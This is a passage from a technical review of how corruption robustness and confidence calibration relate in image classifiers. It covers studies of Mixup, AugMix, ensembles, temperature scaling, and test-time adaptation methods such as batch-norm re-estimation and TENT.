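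Minderer and colleagues made a similar comparison with two real networks, both versions of BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on a large image collection. The bigger version's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. The bigger version had a lower overall penalty as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the labels, whatever the penalty for a mistake in the range they tested. They found the same in the other families and advised choosing the more accurate network in such cases.

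That advice depends on the size of the calibration difference. An ECE difference of 0.9 points is small next to the 13 points between A and B, so the BiT result does not show that accuracy would outweigh severe overconfidence.

### Are larger and more accurate networks worse calibrated?

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that changes that made networks more accurate often made their calibration worse. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-100. In one series, they kept 64 filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer and added layers. In another, they kept 14 layers and added filters. ECE grew substantially in both, while the error rate tended to fall.

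They found the same conflict between accuracy and calibration in two training choices. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's intermediate values, slightly improved the accuracy of a 6-layer network but raised its ECE. With more weight decay, which keeps a network's adjustable values small, calibration kept improving well after accuracy had peaked. These tests all used clean images, so they relate ECE to clean error, not to mCE.

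Minderer and colleagues revisited the question in 2021 with 180 networks from 16 families. Three of the newer families, MLP-Mixer, Vision Transformer (ViT) and BiT, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, however, the 2017 pattern held, and larger networks had a higher ECE on clean images after temperature scaling.

On ImageNet-C, the effect of network size reversed in most families. As corruption severity increased, error and ECE both tended to rise more slowly in larger networks than in smaller ones. ECE also rose more slowly for MLP-Mixer and ViT than for the other families. Among these networks, those that were more accurate on corrupted images were generally also better calibrated on them.

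The number of training images did not explain the differences between families. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Accuracy rose with more images, but the ECE of one version after temperature scaling barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Longer training made networks more accurate but worse calibrated.

The number of bins can determine whether accuracy and calibration seem to agree or conflict. Among the BiT networks, ECE after temperature scaling had a nearly linear relationship with the error rate, and Minderer and colleagues could make that relationship positive or negative by changing the number of bins. Sampling noise, which grows with the number of bins, raises ECE more for less accurate networks. Their main results use 100 bins on 40,000 images, or 400 images per bin. At a confidence of 0.8, noise alone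 would produce an average gap of about 0.016 in such a bin, although the gap would be smaller for confidences near 1. Differences of a few thousandths in ECE are therefore weak evidence that accuracy and calibration agree or that they conflict.

Temperature scaling largely removed the conflict between accuracy and calibration that Hekler and colleagues found in 2025. ConvNeXt's ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016 and the less accurate Vision Transformer's fell from 0.038 to 0.021, leaving ConvNeXt both more accurate and better calibrated. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from confidence that was too low overall, which is a poor indicator of how well it recognises images.

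Which architecture is best calibrated also depends on the images. Minderer and colleagues suspected that networks without convolutions, the small sliding filters used in ResNets, were better calibrated. But Hekler and colleagues found that networks with convolutions were consistently better calibrated than transformers on four medical image datasets, which included X-rays and photographs of skin.

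### Corruption robustness and calibration in 326 models

The broadest comparison is by Hesse and colleagues, who tested 326 publicly available ImageNet models. Their two relevant measures differ somewhat from mCE and ECE.

Their corruption robustness is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy:

$$\text{Corruption robustness}=\frac{\text{accuracy on corrupted images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}$$

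Higher values of this measure are better, and ResNet-50's is 0.51. The measure doesn't use AlexNet as a baseline. Like relative mCE, it can favour a network whose accuracy was already low on uncorrupted images.

Their calibration error combines two measures on clean images:

$$\text{Calibration error}=\sqrt{\mathrm{ECE}\times\mathrm{ACE}}$$

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) is a version of classwise ECE with 15 equal-mass bins per class. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0, so ACE is tiny. ResNet-50's combined value of 0.0021 therefore doesn't mean its confidence is within 0.2 percentage points of its accuracy. If its ECE is about 0.037, as Guo, Tao and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50 of the same accuracy, its ACE is about 0.0001.

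Hesse and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two measures, with a rank correlation of 0.08 and a p-value of 0.16. (The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the measures were unrelated.) If the 326 models were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.11 either way, which would rule out a strong relationship. But many of the models are closely related, so the true margin is wider.

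Clean accuracy had a much stronger rank correlation with corruption robustness (0.62) than with calibration error (−0.12). The negative correlation means more accurate models tended to be slightly better calibrated.

Individual models show how little one measure predicts the other.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corruption robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 58% | 0.32 | 0.0013 |
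| AlexNet | 57% | 0.34 | 0.0017 |
| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.51 | 0.0021 |
| DINOv2-B, only the last layer trained on ImageNet | 85% | 0.79 | 0.0011 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87% | 0.79 | 0.0023 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 85% | 0.78 | 0.0130 |

Three of the models keep almost 80% of their accuracy on corrupted images, but their calibration errors differ by a factor of 12. AlexNet, one of the least robust models, is better calibrated on clean images than two of those three.

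The correlation leaves open whether a robust model is well calibrated on corrupted images, because Hesse and colleagues measured calibration only on clean ones.

### What different kinds of training do to each measure

The same study compared groups of similar models that differed in training or design. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the averages before and after the change. The table includes a p-value only where the paper marks the difference as notable, and the paper's loosest threshold for this is 0.2, much weaker than the usual 0.05.

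| Change | Models per group | Corruption robustness | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: ImageNet-21k instead of the standard ImageNet | 14 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 (p < 0.05) |
| Transformers: ImageNet-21k instead of the standard ImageNet | 16 | 0.69 → 0.75 (p < 0.1) | 0.0046 → 0.0027 (p < 0.05) |
| A1 training, 600 passes through the training images | 19 | 0.50 → 0.06 (p < 0.05) | 0.0044 → 0.0030 (p < 0.2) |
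| A2 training, 300 passes | 19 | 0.50 → 0.06 (p < 0.05) | 0.0044 → 0.0026 (p < 0.05) |
| A3 training, 100 passes | 19 | 0.50 → 0.04 (p < 0.05) | 0.0044 → 0.0048 |
| Vision-language models instead of standard ones | 24 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 (p < 0.05) |

Training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, clearly improved calibration for both designs. The evidence that it improved robustness is weaker. The robustness gain for convolutional networks doesn't meet even the paper's loosest threshold.

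A1, A2 and A3 are training recipes that combine several modern techniques. According to the group averages, the two longer recipes improved calibration but removed most of the models' corruption robustness. Both findings call for caution.

Calibration worsened for ordinary ResNets. ResNet-50's combined calibration error rose from 0.0021 to 0.0034 with A1 and 0.0027 with A2, and the errors of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also rose. The group average still fell, partly because of models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, such as SENet-154, whose error fell from 0.0091 to 0.0032 with A2. In a separate check on five ResNets, Hesse and colleagues found that plain ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.085 with A1 and 0.103 with A2.

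The fall in robustness is suspiciously large. A ResNet-50 trained with A1 classifies 80% of clean images correctly, and a robustness of 0.05 would mean that it classifies only 4% of corrupted ones correctly. Its mCE would be around 120, much worse than AlexNet's. Some models with standard training have similarly low robustness. Three RegNets of different sizes keep between 48% and 60% of their accuracy on corrupted images, but a fourth, of intermediate size, keeps only 2%. This gap could come from how the test prepared the images for certain models, although the published results don't establish the cause. If these values are wrong, the correlation of 0.08 could change too, because the three recipes account for up to 57 of the 326 models.

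Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text, had by far the worst calibration. This seems to conflict with Minderer and colleagues, who found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. Hesse and colleagues point out that CLIP's calibration can depend on its training data. Judging by the numbers, another possible explanation is that many of these models had almost the lowest possible confidence in every label.

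Suppose a model is right 82% of the time but always has a confidence of about 0.001. Its ECE is about 0.82. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures of each class, and if ACE's top bin of about 3,333 images contains all of them, the gap is about 0.014 in that bin and 0.001 in each of the other 14. The average is about 0.0019, so the combined calibration error is

$$\sqrt{0.82\times0.0019}\approx0.039$$

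The largest SigLIP 2 model in the study has an accuracy of 82% and a calibration error of 0.0389. Vision-language models compare a picture with each class name, and the similarity scores are usually close together. The models normally multiply these scores by a large factor before applying softmax. Without that factor, all classes would get almost equal probabilities. These figures don't prove that the factor was left out, and that explanation doesn't fit every model, since one large CLIP network has a calibration error of only 0.011. If the factor was left out, temperature scaling would remove much of the difference.

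### Do accuracy and calibration get worse together under corruption?

A network's calibration on clean images may not predict its robustness well, but corruption can worsen both accuracy and calibration at the same time. If accuracy falls and confidence stays the same, an overconfident network's ECE rises by the same amount that accuracy falls.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Bench*, measured both kinds of damage in medical images. They tested 15 pretrained networks on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, keeping each network fixed and training only a simple classifier on its output. Two networks could not handle retinal images, which left 43 combinations of network and image collection. The researchers then applied blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping, each at three severities.

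They used AUROC instead of mCE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a condition gets a higher score for that condition than a randomly chosen image without it. Like mCE, AUROC doesn't change if the probabilities change but their order stays the same.

Across the 43 combinations, the loss in AUROC and the rise in ECE had a correlation of 0.63. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, each accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. Networks that became worse at distinguishing conditions also tended to become worse calibrated, but there were many exceptions. On skin images, MedGemma and MedSigLIP still separated the classes well under corruption, but their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094, respectively. On chest X-rays, no network's ECE rose by more than 0.038. The correlation combines three very different tasks, so some of it may come from differences between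 tasks rather than networks.

This result is compatible with the near-zero correlation in the study of 326 models because Lin and colleagues compared changes caused by corruption, while Hesse and colleagues compared robustness with calibration on clean images. On clean images, the medical networks showed no consistent pattern either. The rank correlation between AUROC and good calibration was 0.76 on retinal images, −0.03 on skin images and −0.28 on chest X-rays.

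In six tests by Lin and colleagues, recalibration again lowered ECE, by 54% to 77%, while AUROC changed by only about 0.001 on average. For DINOv2 on retinal images, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

Corruption can lower the ECE of an underconfident network. Hekler and colleagues averaged results over 19 corruption types in ImageNet-C and found that the ECE of the newer networks, which were underconfident, fell as severity increased, even though their error rate rose. This happened because their accuracy dropped towards their confidence. ECE rose with severity for the older networks, which were already overconfident. The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, where ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower than on ImageNet for the newer networks and 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older ones.

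ECE can therefore fall under corruption because a network's accuracy has dropped closer to its low confidence, so a lower ECE is not always a sign of robustness.

Networks with similar ECE on clean images can also have very different ECE under corruption. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, the average clean ECE on two collections of colour images was 0.023 for networks first trained on satellite data and 0.024 for general-purpose networks. Under artificial clouds at severity 3, the averages were 0.44 and 0.25, respectively.

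When clouds covered the picture, the satellite networks' internal values changed less, but the networks lost just as much of the information needed for the task and remained overconfident. The smaller change was therefore not a sign of robustness. At the highest cloud severity, average accuracy across the networks in the study fell to 15%, but confidence stayed so high that a rule for rejecting uncertain labels accepted nearly every label.

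## Training on mixed images lowers corruption error and can leave confidence too low

Mixup blends pairs of training images and also blends their labels. Networks trained this way usually make fewer mistakes on corrupted images. Strong blending can also make them underconfident, so it can raise ECE while lowering corruption error.

### How Mixup works

Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick two training pictures at random, such as a cat and a dog.
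2. Draw a random proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
3. Blend the pictures pixel by pixel in that proportion, and blend their labels in the same proportion.
4. Train the network on the blended picture with the blended label.

As formulas, with pictures $x_i$ and $x_j$ and labels $y_i$ and $y_j$,

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with brightness 0.9 in the cat picture and 0.4 in the dog picture gets brightness 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. The next table gives the training penalty (log loss) for this blend and for an unmixed cat picture.

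| Probability of cat | Probability of dog | Penalty for the 70/30 blend | Penalty for the unmixed cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training always rewards more confidence in the right class. With the blend, the penalty is lowest when the network gives the class with the larger share a probability of 0.70, so it learns to spread probability over both classes.

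The mixing strength, $\alpha$, controls how evenly two pictures are blended. At a strength of 1.0, every proportion is equally likely, and the larger share averages 75%. At 0.2, most blends are close to one of the original pictures, and the larger share averages about 90%.

### Why unmixed pictures can get too little confidence

A blend that is 95% cat looks almost the same as an unmixed picture of a cat. If a network can't distinguish blends that are at least 90% cat from an unmixed cat, and every proportion is equally common, the best probability to assign to all of them is about 0.95. A network that could detect the exact proportion in every blend would instead give an unmixed cat a probability close to 1.

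Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, describe the effect by splitting Mixup's labels into an average part and random variation around it. The average part is

$$\bar{y}+\bar{\lambda}\,(y_i-\bar{y})$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average label in the training set and $\bar{\lambda}$ is the average share of the larger picture. With ten equally common classes and a strength of 1.0, the correct class gets 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.775, and each of the other nine gets 0.025. In this respect, Mixup works like label smoothing.

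One way to test this explanation is to blend the images but not the labels. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) did this with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*. At a strength of 1.0, ordinary Mixup had an ECE of 12.30%, and leaving the labels unmixed lowered it to 1.92%. On CIFAR-100, leaving them unmixed lowered the ECE only from 11.92% to 9.90%, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.4%, so blended labels also contribute to Mixup's gain in accuracy.

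*InstructMixup* (2026) edits parts of training images but keeps their original labels. It reports an ECE of 2.8% on CIFAR-100, the lowest among the mixing methods it compares, and attributes this to the unmixed labels.

Early research found that Mixup improved calibration. *On Mixup Training* (2019) reported this for single networks, and *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proved it for certain simplified statistical models, with a larger benefit for larger models. Mixing strength explains much of the apparent contradiction, because a little mixing corrects overconfidence but more can leave confidence too low. In Bouniot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ECE was 3.65% with ordinary training, 2.02% at a strength of 0.1, 6.85% at 0.5 and 12.30% at 1.0.

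How much mixing makes confidence too low depends on the network and the data. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) found underconfidence on CIFAR-10 at mixing strengths above 0.1. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) shows a Mixup-trained network that was still overconfident, though less so than one trained without Mixup.

### Clean and corrupted images can give opposite verdicts

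Hu and colleagues, who also refined the CIFAR severity levels, compared three mixing methods:

- **Mixup** blends the pictures themselves.
- **Manifold Mixup** blends the network's internal values for two pictures, part of the way through its calculation.
- **NoisyMix** also blends internal values, adds noise, and trains the network to give similar outputs for a picture and a disturbed copy of it.

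They trained two networks, PreActResNet-18 and WideResNet-28×2, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the training images. They measured ECE with ten equal-width bins. For robustness, they used average accuracy over the 15 corruption types and five severities instead of mCE. The next table shows the PreActResNet-18 results as percentages, with a mixing strength of 2.0 for Manifold Mixup and 1.0 for the other two methods.

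| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.74 | 3.34 | 75.45 | 17.56 | 49.40 | 27.01 |
| Mixup | 95.60 | 14.03 | 79.25 | 12.44 | 53.29 | 11.64 |
| Manifold Mixup | 95.83 | 17.44 | 78.71 | 15.11 | 53.31 | 12.73 |
| NoisyMix | 95.64 | 20.23 | 91.47 | 20.76 | 71.60 | 21.88 |

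Mixup raises ECE from 3.34% to 14.03% on clean CIFAR-10 images but lowers it from 17.56% to 12.44% on corrupted ones. Whether Mixup appears to harm or improve calibration therefore depends on which images are tested.

Both results are consistent with Mixup lowering confidence. An ordinary network is only slightly overconfident on clean images, so a large cut in confidence makes it underconfident. On corrupted images, it is far too confident, so the same cut brings its confidence closer to its accuracy. Mixup also narrows this gap by raising accuracy on those images.

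NoisyMix has by far the best accuracy on corrupted images, but on CIFAR-10-C its ECE is higher than that of ordinary training. Its accuracy drops only about 4 points under corruption, so its confidence is also too low on corrupted images. Three of the 15 test corruptions are types of noise, so some of its accuracy advantage may come from the noise it adds during training.

The results also depend on the network. With WideResNet-28×2, NoisyMix lowered ECE on CIFAR-10-C from 17.95% to 10.97%, while Mixup lowered it only to 16.69% and raised ECE on clean images from 3.24% to 20.95%.

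Mixup can improve calibration on both clean and corrupted images. In Bouniot and colleagues' tests of a ResNet-101, averaged over four training runs, it lowered ECE from 4.30% to 2.20% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.80% to 14.25% on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on the corrupted images rose from 72.4% to 77.5%.

### What stronger mixing gains and costs

Hu and colleagues also varied the mixing strength. The next table shows their results for NoisyMix with PreActResNet-18.

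| Mixing strength | CIFAR-100-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C ECE (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69.04 | 4.07 | 91.49 | 4.17 |
| 0.4 | 70.22 | 11.94 | 91.25 | 9.29 |
| 0.6 | 70.22 | 10.53 | 90.81 | 9.22 |
| 1.0 | 71.26 | 21.67 | 91.45 | 21.17 |

Raising the strength from 0.2 to 1.0 adds 2.2 points of accuracy and 17.6 points of ECE on CIFAR-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE rises just as much, but accuracy doesn't improve.

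NoisyMix provides most of its benefit at a strength of 0.2. At that strength, it is almost 20 points more accurate on CIFAR-100-C than ordinary training, and its ECE is 4.07% instead of 27.01%. The two measures therefore conflict over the last few points of accuracy.

Hu and colleagues used a single random seed, so their tables don't show how much results vary between training runs. But they also ran the same NoisyMix settings on different hardware in two experiments, which gives some idea of the variation. With the gradient penalty described below, ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 7.60% in one and 10.72% in the other. The rise from about 4% to 21% is much too large to come from such variation, but differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance.

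### The gradient penalty

To reduce the calibration error, Hu and colleagues add a second penalty to training, in a method they call DRO-Augment. It comes from distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a network for the worst case among all datasets that differ only slightly from the training data. Finding that worst case exactly is difficult, so they use an approximation:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i+\rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_x\ell_i\rVert^q\right)^{1/q}$$

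Here $\ell_i$ is the usual penalty for blended picture $i$, and $\nabla_x\ell_i$ is its gradient, which measures how quickly that penalty changes as the pixels change. $q$ sets how much the largest gradients count. Moving the pixels by a small distance $\rho$ can raise the usual penalty by about $\rho$ times the size of the gradient. Minimising $R$ therefore favours networks whose performance changes little when the picture changes slightly.

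The next table shows results on corrupted images, without and with the gradient penalty, for PreActResNet-18.

| Training | Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | CIFAR-10-C | 79.25 → 80.75 | 12.44 → 7.25 |
| Mixup | CIFAR-100-C | 53.29 → 54.24 | 11.64 → 9.80 |
| Manifold Mixup | CIFAR-10-C | 78.71 → 77.99 | 15.11 → 10.68 |
| Manifold Mixup | CIFAR-100-C | 53.31 → 54.35 | 12.73 → 11.30 |
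| NoisyMix | CIFAR-10-C | 91.47 → 91.72 | 20.76 → 7.77 |
| NoisyMix | CIFAR-100-C | 71.60 → 71.46 | 21.88 → 12.95 |

The penalty lowered ECE in all six cases and changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. On clean images, it reversed only part of the increase in ECE caused by mixing. Mixup's clean ECE on CIFAR-10 fell from 14.03% to 7.54%, still more than twice the 3.34% of ordinary training.

The penalty is less useful when mixing is weak. At a mixing strength of 0.2, it raised Mixup's ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 8.46% to 10.69% and NoisyMix's from 4.07% to 5.74%. Mixing less, without the penalty, may work as well as strong mixing with it. On CIFAR-10-C, NoisyMix had an ECE of 4.17% and an accuracy of 91.49% at a strength of 0.2 without the penalty. At full strength with the penalty, its ECE was 7.77% and its accuracy was 91.72%. The penalty is easier to justify on CIFAR-100-C, where strong mixing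 improves accuracy.

Hu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained network's worst-case loss can exceed the lowest achievable one. The proof doesn't cover ECE, so the evidence for better calibration comes from the experiments.

### Mixup combined with ensembles

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that combining ensembles with Mixup made networks more accurate but worse calibrated on clean images, even though each method had improved calibration on its own.

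Ensembling and Mixup both lower confidence. Suppose four ordinary networks have an average confidence of 0.98, and disagreements between them reduce the ensemble's confidence to 0.96. If the ensemble is right 96% of the time, it is well calibrated. If Mixup has already lowered the average confidence to 0.92, the same disagreements reduce it to 0.90, which is too low for the same accuracy. Label smoothing had a similar effect in the paper's tests, especially when it was strong.

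Their remedy, CAMixup, turns Mixup on or off separately for each class. After every pass through the training pictures, it compares accuracy and mean confidence for each class on a validation set. If the network is underconfident on a class, CAMixup turns Mixup off for that class during the next pass. On CIFAR-10, CAMixup used Mixup for cars and ships in fewer than 10% of the passes, and for cats and dogs in more than 80%.

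The next table shows results for Wide ResNets, averaged over five training runs. Each ensemble has four members that share most of their parameters, a design called BatchEnsemble.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | CIFAR-10-C accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C ECE (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE (%) | CIFAR-100-C ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 96.2 | 1.8 | 77.5 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 19.1 |
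| Ensemble with Mixup | 97.0 | 6.4 | 80.0 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Ensemble with CAMixup | 96.9 | 1.2 | 81.1 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

As in Hu and colleagues' experiments, Mixup worsened calibration on clean images but improved it on corrupted ones. CAMixup fixed the problem on clean images and kept nearly all of the improvement on corrupted ones.

CAMixup worked less well for ensembles of four fully separate networks. Their clean ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.78% without Mixup, 6.15% with Mixup and 1.92% with CAMixup. On ImageNet, Mixup raised the BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, so there was little to correct.

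### AugMix: lower corruption error without blended labels

AugMix blends several altered copies of the same picture, so the label doesn't need to change. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, designed it as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of a picture, each with one to three random changes, such as a rotation.
2. Blend the copies in random proportions, then blend the result with the original.
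3. Repeat this to get a second blended picture.
4. Train the network to label the original correctly and to give similar probabilities for all three pictures.

They left out changes that overlap with the test corruptions, including contrast, brightness, blur and noise.

On ImageNet-C, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Compared with the standard ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7, the reduction is about 8 points instead of 12.

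The next table compares AugMix with Mixup on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over four network designs. The calibration error uses squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with ordinary ECE.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C (%) | Calibration error, clean (%) | Calibration error, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.0 | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Mixup | 23.5 | 13.9 | 11.4 |
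| AugMix | 12.5 | 3.6 | 8.5 |

AugMix improved all three measures, so lower corruption error doesn't have to come with worse calibration on clean images. This is consistent with blended labels causing Mixup's underconfidence but doesn't prove it, because the two methods also train on different images and AugMix has an extra training goal. Hendrycks and colleagues measured how each part of AugMix affected error. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C, random changes alone lowered the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, adding blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the goal of similar probabilities lowered it to 11.2%.

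AugMix also combined better with ensembles. Wen and colleagues found that a BatchEnsemble trained with AugMix had an ECE of 1.02% on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on CIFAR-10-C. On clean CIFAR-100 images, however, AugMix raised the ECE of four separate networks from 2.1% to 5.13%.

### Can temperature scaling repair a Mixup-trained network?

Wang and colleagues tested how well temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training with Mixup, and averaged the results over three runs. The next table shows ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images at a mixing strength of 1.0.

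| Network | Ordinary: before scaling (%) | Ordinary: after scaling (%) | Mixup: before scaling (%) | Mixup: after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.33 | 0.65 | 12.1 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.99 | 0.79 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-110 | 3.78 | 0.83 | 10.5 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-152 | 3.47 | 0.65 | 11.2 | 0.76 |

Temperature scaling removed more than 90% of the Mixup networks' calibration error. Wang and colleagues emphasise that Mixup still had higher calibration error than ordinary training in about 82% of comparisons after scaling, across four image collections and three mixing strengths. But on CIFAR-10 at full strength, the difference was at most 0.3 points, and Mixup improved accuracy by more than 1 point. Bouniot and colleagues found a larger difference for a ResNet-101, whose ECE after scaling was 1.47% with Mixup and 0.58% with ordinary training.

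Wang and colleagues' own remedy, mixup inference in training (MIT), shows the network two different blends of the same two pictures, such as 80/20 and 30/70. If the outputs blend in the same proportions as the pictures, solving two equations gives the output for each unmixed picture, so the network can train on the original labels. On average, one version improved both accuracy and ECE after scaling in all four collections. However, MIT nearly doubles the training time. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports about 25,200 seconds for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, compared with 13,700 for ordinary training.

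That paper also describes an alternative that needs less computation. It trains the whole network with Mixup, then freezes most of it and retrains only the final part on unmixed images, with some connections randomly switched off. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the average ECE from 4.86% to 3.29%, and accuracy stayed at about 80.8%.

Bouniot and colleagues instead mix similar pictures strongly and dissimilar ones weakly, because a blend of very different pictures is more likely to have a misleading label. With a ResNet-101, their method had an ECE of 0.47% on CIFAR-10 after scaling, slightly lower than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10-C, without scaling, its ECE was 6.87%, about half of Mixup's 14.25%, and it was 1.9 points more accurate.

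Ordinary training followed by temperature scaling is not always the better choice. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) prove that, for a general set of problems, this method works less well as classes overlap more. Classes overlap when the same picture could belong to more than one of them. A modified form of Mixup can still be reasonably well calibrated in such cases. When they created overlap in experiments by making some training labels wrong, Mixup was much better calibrated than ordinary training.

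A temperature fitted on clean images can also undo Mixup's benefit on corrupted ones. Wen and colleagues found that adding temperature scaling to CAMixup lowered ECE further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

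## Adapting a model to test images lowers corruption error and can push confidence too high

Unlike Mixup and AugMix, which are applied during training, test-time adaptation changes the network during use, using unlabelled test images. It usually lowers the error rate on corrupted images, but its effect on ECE varies. Updating the network's stored statistics often lowers ECE, while training the network to make more confident predictions on the test images can raise it.

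### Re-estimating the normalisation statistics

Many image networks, including ResNets, contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's intermediate values. These values come in channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern. For each channel, the layer subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation:

$$\hat{z}=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

During training, the network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch of images. After training, it normally uses fixed values averaged over the training images, which can be wrong for corrupted images.

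Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. An edge in a clear picture has a value of 3.0, which becomes 1.0 after normalisation. Fog weakens the whole channel, lowering its mean to 1.0, its standard deviation to 0.5 and the edge's value to 1.5. Normalising with the stored statistics now gives −0.5, so the next layer receives a weak signal instead of a strong one. Normalising with statistics computed from foggy pictures gives (1.5 − 1.0) ÷ 0.5 = 1.0, the same value as in the clear picture.

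The simplest form of test-time adaptation makes only this replacement. It needs no labels and leaves the network's trained parameters unchanged. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested it on ImageNet-C in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*. It lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 50.7%. It also lowered the mCE of the network that led the ResNet-50 leaderboard from 53.6 to 45.4.

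A small batch gives unreliable statistics, so the researchers also blended them with the stored ones:

$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images in the batch, and $N$ sets how much weight the training statistics get. The variance follows the same rule. If $N$ is 16, a single test image has a weight of 1/17 and a batch of eight has a weight of 1/3. Adapting to one image at a time lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4, and adapting to batches of eight lowered it to 65.0.

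Adaptation did not lower mCE for networks pretrained on very large image collections. A large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images had an mCE of 45.7 without adaptation and 47.3 with it.

### How entropy minimisation raises confidence

TENT, a widely used adaptation method, adds a second step. It also computes new normalisation statistics, but then trains the network to make sharper predictions. Sharpness here means low entropy, which is

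$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has a probability of 1. With two classes, it is 0.61 at a confidence of 0.7, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99.

After each batch, TENT slightly changes the scale and shift that every normalisation layer applies to its channels, to lower the average entropy. The changed network then processes the next batch.

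No label enters the calculation. Suppose a network gives a foggy picture a 0.7 probability of "cat" and 0.3 of "dog". The logit for cat is then higher by $d=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. The slope of the entropy with respect to this difference is

$$\frac{dH}{dd}=-p(1-p)\,d\approx-0.7\times0.3\times0.85\approx-0.18$$

A step of size 1 therefore raises $d$ by 0.18, to 1.03, and the confidence rises to 0.74. The next table compares this step with one of the same size in ordinary training, which uses the label.

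| Update | New probability of "cat" if the picture shows a cat | If it shows a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Entropy minimisation | 0.74 | 0.74 |

If 70% of the labels predicted with a confidence of 0.7 are right, the network is well calibrated at that level before the update. If the update changes no labels, the network is then overconfident by 4 points, and repeated updates can widen the gap to almost 30 points.

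In a real network, some predicted labels change because all images share the same scales and shifts. An update driven by images the network is confident about can correct the label of one it is unsure about. ECE can then fall if accuracy rises faster than confidence.

Entropy minimisation also has a useless solution. A network that labels every picture "cat" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, which is the lowest possible value.

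### Experiments in which both measures improved

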